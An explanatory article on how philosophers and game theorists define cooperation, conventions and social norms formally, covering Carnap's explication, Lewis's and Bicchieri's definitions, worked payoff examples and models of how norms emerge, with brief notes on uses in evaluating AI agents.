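# Defining cooperation and social norms mathematically

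## What does it take to define a social concept mathematically?

Cooperation, norm, convention and respect are everyday words for ways people deal with one another. A mathematical definition of such a word is a condition, written in numbers, sets or logical symbols, that determines whether the word applies in each case within a model. Philosophers, economists, logicians and computer scientists have worked on such definitions since about the middle of the twentieth century, mostly using formal logic and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

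In daily life, people can use social concepts without defining them mathematically. A passer-by can see that two neighbours clearing snow from a shared drive are cooperating. But a proof must start from an exact premise, a test must have a pass mark, and a program that acts on the condition "if they are cooperating" needs a procedure that returns yes or no.

In the literature on AI, exact definitions of cooperation have three uses. Developers can train a system on one if it yields a number that training can raise or lower. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) proposes such a number, altruistic regret, which is roughly how much worse a partner fares with the AI than under a good joint arrangement. Evaluators can base a test on one. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) starts from a known formal definition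 of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and adds a wide range of partners. Its tests use only settings where an agent does well if, and only if, it takes up chances for mutual gain. Legislators can write a definition into law. For example, an inspector who enforces a ban on collusion between pricing programs has to know what counts as collusion. More definitions are wanted than exist so far. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* invites proposals for definitions and metrics of what AI systems tend to do, rather than what they can do, and marks the topic as high priority.

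### Carnap's method of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) gave the best-known account of what makes one formal definition of a concept such as cooperation better than another. In his method, which he called explication, one replaces a vague concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum) that serves a stated purpose better. He had earlier called much the same procedure rational reconstruction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses that phrase for her account of social norms.

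*Broadening Explication* (Österblom, 2025) describes the two steps of explication in detail. The first is to make the vague concept as clear as ordinary words allow, usually with examples of what it does and does not cover. Someone explicating "salt" might say that they mean the stuff in the kitchen, not the chemist's wider class of compounds. Carnap complained that philosophers skip this step and start answering questions like "What is justice?" at once. For cooperation, a first clarification might begin from GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which describes problems of cooperation as cases where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. This leaves open questions such as how to add up welfare across people and whether the agents must intend the improvement.

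In the second step the explicator gives explicit rules for using the new concept, and judges it by four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap's own example is heat. He imagined a language that at first had only words like "hot" and "warm", which sort things into kinds, then gained "warmer", which ranks them, and at last acquired temperature, which gives each thing a number. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, checks the step from "warmer", as the skin feels it, to temperature against each criterion:

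- Similarity: in most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher.
- Exactness: thermometers supply precise rules for applying the concept.
- Fruitfulness: temperature appears in general laws, such as the ideal gas law.
- Simplicity: both the rules and the laws are simple. Carnap gave this criterion the least weight and used it only to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three.

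Carnap required an exact concept to agree with the one it replaces only "in most cases". For example, a moderately heated room feels warmer to someone who enters it from the cold outside than it did when they entered from an overheated room, even if the thermometer shows the same reading both times. Carnap did not count this against the concept of temperature. People now say that they were mistaken about the room, so they use the exact concept to correct judgments made with the older one.

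Zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish with one that covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. They accepted the exclusion of whales and seals because the remaining animals had far more in common, which allowed more general statements about them. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, see a standing tension here, because an explicator often gains fruitfulness only by giving up similarity to the everyday concept.

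No explication is the correct one, because the starting concept is vague and there is nothing exact for the new concept to match. Several explications of the same word can serve different purposes. An explicator can therefore propose a definition of "cooperation" even if, as some writers suspect, the word has no exact definition of its own.

*Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) stresses, against many readers of Carnap, that exactness does not require symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which the International Astronomical Union defined in 2006 as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The definition is exact enough to exclude Pluto, yet it contains no mathematics. Defining a concept numerically also does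 not guarantee that it will be useful, and a "cooperation score" could fail as some quantities in psychology have. Carnap mentioned some that researchers defined by an exact description of a test and then dropped because the scores turned out to have no lawful connection with anything else.

The criteria are somewhat harder to apply to social concepts. Carnap measured fruitfulness by the number of laws or theorems that a concept helps to state, but studies of society have few exceptionless laws. The philosopher Philip Kitcher would count a concept as fruitful if it helps to answer its field's significant questions. Österblom replies that this standard is too general to give much guidance to someone building a concept. He also points out that physicists could let "force" and "energy" drift away from ordinary speech, whereas it is often important for concepts such as trust, health or democracy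 to stay close to everyday language. That seems true of cooperation too, so similarity matters more here than it did for temperature. If a law bans collusion but defines it very differently from ordinary usage, courts will punish people for conduct that most people wouldn't call collusion.

### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who studied ordinary language, attacked the method in 1963. He wrote that answering a philosophical question about an everyday concept by supplying a scientific concept is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

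Pinder shows that there is an argument behind the joke. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so it looks as if the plate is neither. Each step seems sound, but the conclusion seems absurd. Replacing warmth with temperature removes the puzzle, because a plate can have a temperature that Jessica or Luke has misjudged. But it doesn't explain why neither of them seemed wrong about the plate's warmth, which is what Strawson wanted explained. He allowed that an explicator could instead build an exact concept very close to the everyday one, but he thought the useful work would then be describing how the two concepts relate, which requires describing the everyday concept.

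Carnap replied that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, of dodging the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, sides with Carnap overall but finds this reply inadequate, because Strawson's problem was about natural language itself, whereas the bacteriologist's was never about the pocketknife. Carnap had a better example in Zeno's paradoxes, the ancient arguments that motion is impossible. Zeno stated them in ordinary words, but it took the exact concepts of the theory of infinite series to show which step fails.

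Maher's own reply is more modest and more useful. Settling whether an exact counterpart of an ordinary sentence is true helps with the original question in three ways. First, trying to write the counterpart often exposes an ambiguity or a gap. Second, if the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones well elsewhere, the exact answer is some evidence for the ordinary one. Third, one can translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces. Maher tried this on the claim that observing something that is both F and G makes the law "All F are G" more probable. Formalising the claim showed that it is incomplete until someone specifies the background evidence. Maher proved that the exact version is false when there is no background evidence, and the proof still made sense in plain terms.

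Pinder accepts that such arguments give exact concepts a real part in solving the old problem, provided that the ordinary concept stays in use next to the exact one, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. Österblom is less troubled by Strawson's objection and holds that an explication may change the subject if the new question is more worth asking. *The Old Problem Problem* argues, by contrast, that the objection has never had a fully satisfactory answer and has a deeper form, which is that even someone who stays on the subject may leave the original problem unsolved.

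For social concepts Pinder's condition has practical force. A team that defines cooperation by a formula and trains a system to score well on it has learned something about the formula. To learn whether the system cooperates, the team has to go back to the ordinary word and compare. Such comparisons can be empirical. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach, whose experiment Pinder describes, tested a formula for how well a hypothesis *h* explains evidence *e*:

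(Pr(*h*|*e*) − Pr(*h*|not *e*)) / (Pr(*h*|*e*) + Pr(*h*|not *e*))

Here Pr(*h*|*e*) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Participants watched someone draw black and white balls from one of two urns, without knowing which, and after each draw rated how well "the balls come from urn A" and "the balls come from urn B" explained the results. On average, the formula came closer to their ratings than any rival measure he tested. A researcher could use the same method to compare a formula for cooperation with people's judgments.

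### A running example and its vocabulary

Most of the definitions in the following sections use a small set of terms from game theory, and one game can introduce several of them. In this game, Ana and Ben each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player. The table gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

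| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs represent everything the players care about. If Ana would hate to exploit Ben, her payoff of 4 for doing so is too high, and they are playing a different game.

If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection gives her more either way, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. If she thinks Ben will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperation is worth 3*p* to her on average and defection is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. Defection is therefore better by exactly 1, whatever she believes about Ben. Ben is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1.

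Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A player who switched to cooperation alone would lower their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium of this game, because in every other cell at least one player would gain by switching to defection. Other games have several equilibria. If two colleagues only need to save their work in the same file format, they are in equilibrium whenever both use the same one.

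A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because both players' payoffs rise from 1 to 3. Moving from Ana's lone defection to mutual cooperation is not, because Ana's payoff drops from 4 to 3, even though the total payoff rises from 4 to 6. In a research agenda on cooperation failures, the EA Foundation uses the term "social dilemma" for games where all players gain if they all cooperate, but it may still be rational for each player to defect. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

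*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* defines altruistic regret by comparing what the partner actually received with what the partner would have received in a particular Nash equilibrium. Among the equilibria that leave no room for a Pareto improvement, it uses the one that is worst for the partner. The regret is the sum of the differences over all rounds. If the partner would have received 3 a round but received 1 a round for ten rounds, the regret is 20. Choosing the worst equilibrium is a decision about what the partner is owed, and a different designer could have picked a more generous one.

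The game itself labels each action "cooperate" or "defect", so an experimenter can easily classify what a player did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* acknowledges this advantage but warns that cooperative behaviour in such simple settings is not enough to be confident of cooperation in the real world. Richer models come closer to providing that confidence.

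In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The prisoner's dilemma and a sale are both examples. If a bicycle is worth 50 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, any price in between benefits both, but the owner wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one.

A stochastic game runs over many steps, and the players' joint actions change the state of the world, sometimes with an element of chance. For example, two crews might fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next season, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each crew takes 10 tonnes, 80 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 40, only 20 remain, and the lake holds 40 the next season. Each crew's catch changes the game that both crews play the next season, and the single table above cannot represent that change.

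A formal specification states required behaviour in a language with exact meaning, so that someone can check compliance. Suppose Ana and Ben play their game repeatedly, and Ana must cooperate in the round after any round in which Ben cooperates. In temporal logic the rule is □(*b* → ○*a*), where □ means "in every round", → means "if … then", ○ means "in the next round", and *b* and *a* stand for "Ben cooperates" and "Ana cooperates". If Ben plays cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, while Ana plays cooperate, cooperate, defect, defect, a program checking this record will find one violation, in round four. If both players defect in every round, the program will find no violations because the rule never applies, but few people would call that cooperation.

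## How does game theory define conventions and social norms?

Game theorists define a convention or a social norm by what the members of a group do, what they want, and what they believe about one another. A rule such as "cooperate after any round in which Ben cooperates" is not necessarily a convention or a norm, because Ana could adopt it privately.

### Lewis's definition of convention

Most later work starts from the definition that the American philosopher David Lewis published in his book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to define convention without relying on agreement, because people could not have agreed on the meanings of the first words without already having a language. Bertrand Russell had mocked the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to decide what to call a cow. Lewis took as his model David Hume's example of two men who row a boat in time with each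 other although neither has promised anything, and he used game theory to develop his definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) introduces the definition with a small game. Two people, here Ana and Ben, want to have dinner together but cannot talk beforehand. Each can go to one of two restaurants, and they like both equally.

| | Ben goes to Luigi's | Ben goes to Fabio's |
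|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination problem, a situation in which people can match their actions for mutual benefit in more than one way. Suppose that it comes up every Friday and that both always go to Luigi's. For Lewis, a regularity R in the behaviour of a population P in a recurrent situation S is a convention if and only if five things are true, and are common knowledge in P, whenever S occurs:

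1. All members of P follow R.
2. Each of them expects the others to follow it.
3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. If all but at most one person conform to R, everyone wants that last person to conform too.
5. The same would be true of some alternative regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R.

Meeting at Luigi's on Fridays meets the definition of a convention. Ana and Ben both go there, and each expects the other to. Their payoffs are equal in every cell, so they rank the outcomes identically. If Ana is at Luigi's, both get 1 if Ben comes and 0 if he doesn't, so both want him to come, and the same is true with their roles swapped. Fabio's would have worked equally well, and nobody can eat in both places at once. Eating itself is not a convention, because no alternative would suit people equally well.

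Clause 4 is stricter than Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium, but Ana would prefer that Ben switched to cooperating while she defects, since that would raise her payoff from 1 to 4. In a Lewis convention, nobody wants any player, including themselves, to deviate. Game theorists call this a coordination equilibrium.

The players' interests may differ a little. If a phone call drops, each person would rather the other rang back and paid for the call. But if both ring, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. "Whoever made the call rings back" can still be a convention, because a caller who rings back wants the other to wait, and the other, while waiting, wants the caller to ring. Lewis's final definition allows occasional exceptions, though most of the debate has been about the strict version.

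### Common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a puzzle about three diners, Cathy, Mark and Jennifer, who have eaten spare ribs. Cathy and Mark have sauce on their faces. Each diner sees the other two faces but not their own, so all three know that somebody is messy, but nobody wipes their face. The cook then announces that at least one of them is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody wipes at the first ring, but Cathy and Mark both do at the second.

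Cathy reasons that if her face were clean, Mark would have seen two clean faces, concluded that he was the messy one, and wiped his face at the first ring. He didn't, so her face must be messy. Mark reasons the same way about her. The cook told them something they all already knew, but before he spoke, Cathy could not tell whether Mark knew it.

Let *K*ᵢ(*A*) be the set of possible situations in which person *i* knows *A*. The set *M*₁(*A*), in which everyone knows *A*, is the overlap of the sets *K*ᵢ(*A*) for all members of the group. For *n* > 1, *M*ₙ(*A*) is the overlap of the sets *K*ᵢ(*M*ₙ₋₁(*A*)) for all members. *A* is common knowledge in exactly the situations that belong to every *M*ₙ(*A*).

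Lewis requires common knowledge because each diner's reasons depend on the other's. Ana has a reason to go to Luigi's only if she expects Ben there, and she knows that he has a reason to go only if he expects her. So she needs to expect that he expects her, he needs to expect that she expects this, and so on without end. Common knowledge that both will go to Luigi's provides all these expectations at once.

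Nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs, so Lewis started from a basis, a publicly evident state of affairs such as an announcement or a long run of Fridays at Luigi's. Everyone must have reason to believe that the basis holds. The basis must give each person reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it too, and it must also give each person reason to believe that both will be at Luigi's. If people also know that they share the same standards of inference, these conditions generate the whole series, as conclusions that people could draw but need not actually draw. Lewis later called the word "knowledge" unfortunate, since what people have reason to believe may be false. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that the set-theoretic versions used in economics lose this distinction between belief and reason to believe, though other philosophers think the gap is small.

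Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have argued against requiring common knowledge, and some models of learning support their view. In a model called fictitious play, each player counts how often the others have chosen each action and makes the best reply to those frequencies. Once players reach a strict equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates alone does worse, they stay in it forever, without any beliefs about one another's beliefs. Common knowledge can explain how two people could reason their way to the same restaurant, but they can keep going there without it.

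### Objections to Lewis

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert describes a circle of friends who have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few of them still do it. Lewis's definition implies that they have no such convention, because it allows for occasional exceptions but not for a majority of them.

Gilbert also thinks that Lewis leaves out the "ought". If people have a convention of standing a certain distance apart when they talk, it seems natural to say that they should stand that far apart, but none of the five clauses contains a "should". Lewis had already tried to answer this objection. He argued that once a convention exists, each person can see that others expect and want them to conform, and that conforming also serves their own preferences. Other things being equal, he thought, people ought to do what suits both themselves and others. Someone who breaks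 the convention acts against everybody's preferences, including their own, so others will tend to reproach or distrust them. Gilbert replied that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms. Perfectly rational people could meet all five clauses without ever thinking that anyone ought to conform.

Gilbert seems right that the everyday word "convention" implies an "ought" that Lewis's definition leaves out. In Carnap's terms, the definition is less similar to the everyday concept, but a follower of Lewis can answer that it is more fruitful, because a definition that contained an "ought" could not be used to explain where the "ought" comes from. It is also unclear what kind of "ought" is missing. It does not seem to be a moral one, since a guest who sends no thank-you note has done nothing immoral. It does not seem to depend on the guest's aims either, since many philosophers would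 say that she should have sent a note even if it served none of them.

Tyler Burge objects that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has alternatives. He imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members follow a convention when they speak, but clause 5 cannot be common knowledge among them because they don't know that other languages are possible. Burge agrees with Lewis that conventions are arbitrary, but he attributes the arbitrariness to two facts about the situation: the society came to its language by historical accident, and with similar effort its members could have learned another that served about as well. A defender of Lewis could easily concede this by keeping clause 5 but dropping the requirement that people know it.

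Seumas Miller denies that a convention needs an alternative at all. Suppose two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag. Anyone who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Hunting hare fails clause 4, because a hare hunter doesn't care what the other hunts. Hunting stag therefore has no conventional alternative and fails clause 5, although it looks like it could be a convention.

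Other critics doubt that there is a sharp line between what is conventional and what isn't. Lewis already allowed for degrees of conventionality, depending on how many people satisfy how many clauses of his definition. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argued in 2019 that arbitrariness itself comes in degrees, and in 2021 Cailin O'Connor proposed a measure of it from information theory, based on how likely a solution was to emerge. Entropy, the theory's standard measure of uncertainty, shows how such a scale can work. If a society was equally likely to end up driving on the left or the right, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If one solution would have emerged 99 times in 100, it is about 0.08 bits. On O'Connor's view, almost everything is a little conventional. Carnap admired the same step in the history of heat, when words like "hot" gave way to measured temperature. Anyone who needs a yes or no,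 such as a court or someone writing a program, still has to choose a cut-off and defend it.

The economist Robert Sugden argues that some conventions solve no coordination problem. Two people want an item worth 2. Each can fight for it (Hawk) or be ready to share (Dove). Two Doves get 1 each, a Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Hawks hurt each other and get −1 each. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints ½ for each of two Hawks, but then Hawk would be the better choice against either action and the example would fail.) One possible rule is "play Hawk if you already have the item, and Dove if you don't". An owner who expects a Dove gets 2 by playing Hawk and 1 by playing Dove. A challenger who expects a Hawk gets 0 by playing Dove and −1 by playing Hawk. Neither gains by breaking the rule, and it looks very much like a convention of property. But clause 4 fails, because the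 challenger would prefer the owner to break the rule and share, which would raise the challenger's payoff from 0 to 1.

Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf therefore drop clause 4 but keep most of Lewis's definition. Vanderschraaf argues that this brings the definition closer to Hume, who wanted to explain property. The wider definition also covers reciprocity, as when two academics swap houses every summer and each keeps the other's house tidy as long as the other does the same. However, if a convention requires only that nobody gains by deviating alone and that people could have settled on another equilibrium, then two academics who wreck each other's houses every summer also have one.

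### Conventions that depend on a signal

Under the possession rule, people act differently depending on who has the item, which both can see. A restaurant example shows how to calculate the value of such signals. Ana now prefers Luigi's and Ben prefers Fabio's, but each would still rather meet than not.

| | Ben goes to Luigi's | Ben goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes to Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
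| **Ana goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Always meeting at Luigi's is a Nash equilibrium, and so is always meeting at Fabio's, but the first favours Ana and the second favours Ben. In a third Nash equilibrium, both choose at random. Ana goes to Luigi's with probability 2/3 and Ben with probability 1/3. They meet at Luigi's with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at Fabio's with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and miss each other the rest of the time. Ana's expected payoff is 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3, and Ben's is the same. This is fair, but each would do better even if they always met at the other's favourite restaurant, which gives a payoff of 1.

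Suppose instead that they watch one coin toss and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails. They always meet, and each expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 3/2. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because on heads Ana would be leaving a restaurant where Ben is, and Ben would be leaving one where Ana is. Robert Aumann, the game theorist who introduced the idea in 1974, called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the signals recommend action *a* to a player and *b* to the other, and let *u* be the player's payoff. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if, for both players, every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a*′,

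Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*) [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0.

Whatever a player's signal recommends, they cannot expect to gain by doing something else if the other player follows their own signal. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two players' actions are statistically independent.

Vanderschraaf (1995), in *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, redefines conventions as correlated equilibria that meet a public intentions criterion, under which everyone wants their own intended action to be common knowledge. For example, a driver who intends to stop at a red light wants everyone to know it. A footballer about to take a penalty wants to keep their intention secret, so the random choices of kickers and goalkeepers are an equilibrium but not a convention. The philosopher Brian Skyrms also treats conventions as correlated equilibria. He has since looked at a weaker notion, in which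 players accept the signalling device beforehand but might want to disobey once they see its signal. He calls this a quasi-convention because it may lack the stability people expect of a convention.

### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

All these conventions are arrangements that each person already has an interest in keeping, given that others keep them. A norm of cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is different, because a player whose partner cooperates gains 1 by breaking it. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), reserves the term "social norm" for rules that apply in mixed-motive games like this one. She gives the full definition in the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. Let R be a rule of behaviour for situations of type S, where S is a mixed-motive game. R is a social norm in a population P if P contains a sufficiently large group, the conditional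 followers, each of whom meets two conditions:

- **Contingency.** The person knows that the rule exists and that it applies in situations of type S.
- **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to conform to R in such situations, provided that they have certain expectations about others:
  - (a) *Empirical expectations:* they believe that enough people in P conform to R.
  - And either (b) *normative expectations:* they believe that enough people in P expect them to conform.
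  - Or (b′) *normative expectations with sanctions:* they believe that enough people in P expect them to conform, want them to, and may reward or punish them.

Empirical expectations are about what people will do. The expectations in (b) can also be empirical, but Bicchieri mostly means beliefs about obligation, such as Ana's belief that others think she ought to cooperate. The definition offers two options because some people respond to that belief alone, while others need the prospect of a sanction.

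Under this definition, a norm can exist without being followed. It exists if there are enough conditional followers, and the population follows it if enough of them also have the required expectations and so prefer to conform. There can be many conditional followers even if none of them has those expectations. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone with whom they would have to share, and mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could help and be owed a favour. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found hardly any, yet only a norm of sharing explains their behaviour.

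The 2006 definition also resolves the problem of Gilbert's thank-you notes. Although few of the friends write notes, the norm exists as long as most would write them if they believed that the others did and expected them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a harder case, in which a large group of thieves moves into an honest community. The residents stop expecting honesty and stop being honest, and the entry concludes that the norm would probably cease to exist. Under the 2006 definition, the norm would survive as long as enough residents would still be honest if they expected honesty from one another. A reformer would then only have to restore people's expectations, not change their preferences.

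Expectations can also sustain a norm that hardly anyone likes. Bicchieri describes women who wear a veil because each believes the others think she ought to. If most of them secretly dislike wearing it, each may still take the others' compliance as a sign that they believe in it. People can badly misjudge each other in simpler matters too. In a study of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

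Bicchieri offers the definition as a rational reconstruction and accepts that it departs from ordinary usage in places. Experimenters can test whether a behavior meets it. If cooperation is a social norm for Ana, she must stop wanting to cooperate once she believes that others don't cooperate or don't expect it of her, and a researcher can change those beliefs and see whether she does. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm under this definition, since people do it whatever they expect of others. Bicchieri lets the meaning of "sufficiently large" vary with the norm and with each person's own threshold, so the definition does not settle every case until someone supplies numbers.

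### Putting a norm into the payoffs

Following a norm is also different from being kind. Bicchieri shows this by ranking the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma as people with different motives would. Here are Bicchieri's rankings, with Ana as the person ranking the outcomes.

| Ana's motive | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow self-interest | Only Ben cooperates | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only Ana cooperates |
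| Benevolence | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only Ana cooperates | Only Ben cooperates |
| Pure altruism | Only Ana cooperates | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only Ben cooperates |
| Norm-following | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only Ben cooperates | Only Ana cooperates |

A benevolent Ana would rather be cheated than cheat. If she is following a norm instead, she likes mutual cooperation best, but if one of the two players is going to cheat, she may well prefer to be the one who does.

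Bicchieri turns this into a formula. The numbers in the game now have to stand for material rewards such as money, because the norm will add something else that players care about. The utility of player *i* in an outcome *s* is

*U*ᵢ(*s*) = πᵢ(*s*) − *k*ᵢ × *L*(*s*).

Here πᵢ(*s*) is the player's material payoff, and *L*(*s*) is the largest loss that any breach of the norm causes to someone other than the violator. The constant *k*ᵢ ≥ 0 measures how sensitive the player is to the norm. The norm is a function from what others do to what one ought to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, it prescribes cooperation if the player's partner cooperates and nothing if the partner defects.

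In the running example, nobody breaks the norm when both cooperate or both defect, so those utilities stay at 3 and 1. If Ana defects while Ben cooperates, she breaks it, and Ben gets 0 where he would have had 3. The loss is 3, and both players mind it. Ana's utility is 4 − 3*k* with her own *k*, and Ben's is 0 − 3*k* with his. With *k* = 2 for both, the game becomes:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
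|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | −6, −2 |
| **Ana defects** | −2, −6 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if neither player gains by defecting alone, which requires 4 − 3*k* ≤ 3, or *k* ≥ 1/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any *k*, because a player who switches to cooperation alone gets −3*k* instead of 1. When *k* ≥ 1/3, the norm therefore turns a game with one equilibrium into a coordination game with two.

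Which of them the players reach depends on what they expect. If Ana thinks that Ben will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperation is worth 3*p* − 3*k*(1 − *p*) to her and defection is worth (4 − 3*k*)*p* + (1 − *p*). The difference is 6*kp* − 3*k* − 1. With *k* = 0 this is −1, as in the original game. With *k* above 1/3, she should cooperate if *p* is greater than 1/2 + 1/(6*k*), which is 7/12 when *k* = 2. However much she cares about the norm, she will not cooperate unless she thinks that Ben is more likely than not to do the same. (Bicchieri's appendix works a similar example in which mutual cooperation pays 2. It puts the threshold at 1/2, but the payoffs there give 5/7.)

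The formula makes the strong assumption that a single number, *k*, measures both Ana's dislike of being cheated and her dislike of cheating, although people may feel these very differently. The line between convention and norm also depends on how one models the situation. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is an equilibrium only if a norm changes the payoffs, but in Sugden's repeated version it is an equilibrium without that change, and he calls it a convention.

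### How conventions and norms arise

None of these definitions explains why a group ends up with one equilibrium and not another. Lewis relied on salience, the way one option can stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling had asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Gilbert objected that salience gives people no reason to choose an option unless they can assume that others will choose it too.

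Evolutionary game theorists try to explain conventions without salience. In their most common model, the replicator dynamic, a strategy spreads at a rate that depends on how far its average payoff exceeds the population's average. Suppose a large population plays the first restaurant game in random pairs, and a share *x* goes to Luigi's. Those people meet their partner with probability *x*, and the others with probability 1 − *x*. The share then changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1), which is positive when *x* is above one half and negative when it is below. So a population that starts with 51 percent at Luigi's ends up entirely there, and one that starts with 49 percent ends up entirely at Fabio's. Skyrms similarly found that in certain games where a sender has to convey a message to a receiver, a shared code almost always emerges, and which code emerges depends on chance.

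The replicator dynamic comes from biology, where animals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and it is less obvious why people's choices should follow it. There is some evidence that they do. Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who played small signalling games in a laboratory behaved much as the model predicts. Sugden has a deeper worry, which applies to all learning models. Someone who has seen Ben at Luigi's ten times could infer that he always goes there, or that he goes there ten times and then changes. People coordinate only if they infer the same pattern from the past, so Sugden thinks learning models still depend on salience.

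Norms that require people to sacrifice something are harder to explain. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a "norms game" in which agents differed in boldness, their readiness to break a norm, and in vengefulness, their readiness to accept a loss to punish others who broke it. Agents stopped punishing, and everyone broke the norm. When Axelrod added a meta-norm, under which agents also punished anyone who failed to punish, boldness disappeared and the norm was stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the meta-norm then also needs something to uphold it.

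A 2004 model by Bicchieri, John Duffy and Gil Tolle did not include punishment. Agents played a trust game with the same partner for between 1 and 30 rounds and could choose from 4 unconditional and 16 conditional strategies. As the number of rounds grew, a norm of trust and reciprocity emerged. It came from several strategies that survived together and led to much the same behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with any definition that identifies a norm with one strategy.

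### Newer models

Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, sorts recent work into four approaches. In classical game theory, a norm is an equilibrium among people who want to conform and have correct beliefs about what others do and approve of. The requirement that beliefs be correct is stronger than anything in Bicchieri's definition, and it excludes the case where women wear the veil only because each misjudges what the others think.

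Evolutionary models drop the assumption that players are experienced and fully rational. In these models, a wish to be like others can sustain different norms in different places when people choose among a few options, such as dress codes. When the options lie on a sliding scale, as with the size of a tip, behaviour drifts to a single level that other motives determine. Sontuoso warns that the outcomes of some evolutionary models are so sensitive to small changes in the parameters that hardly any observation could refute the models.

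Agent-based models simulate individuals who differ from one another and have particular neighbours, and the simulations need not settle into an equilibrium. In one such model of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation did best near the border between order and chaos. Some of these simulations give messy results with few general lessons. In the fourth approach, multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents find rewarding behaviour by trial and error in stochastic games. Some of this work treats a norm as a classification of acts, which others enforce with sanctions.

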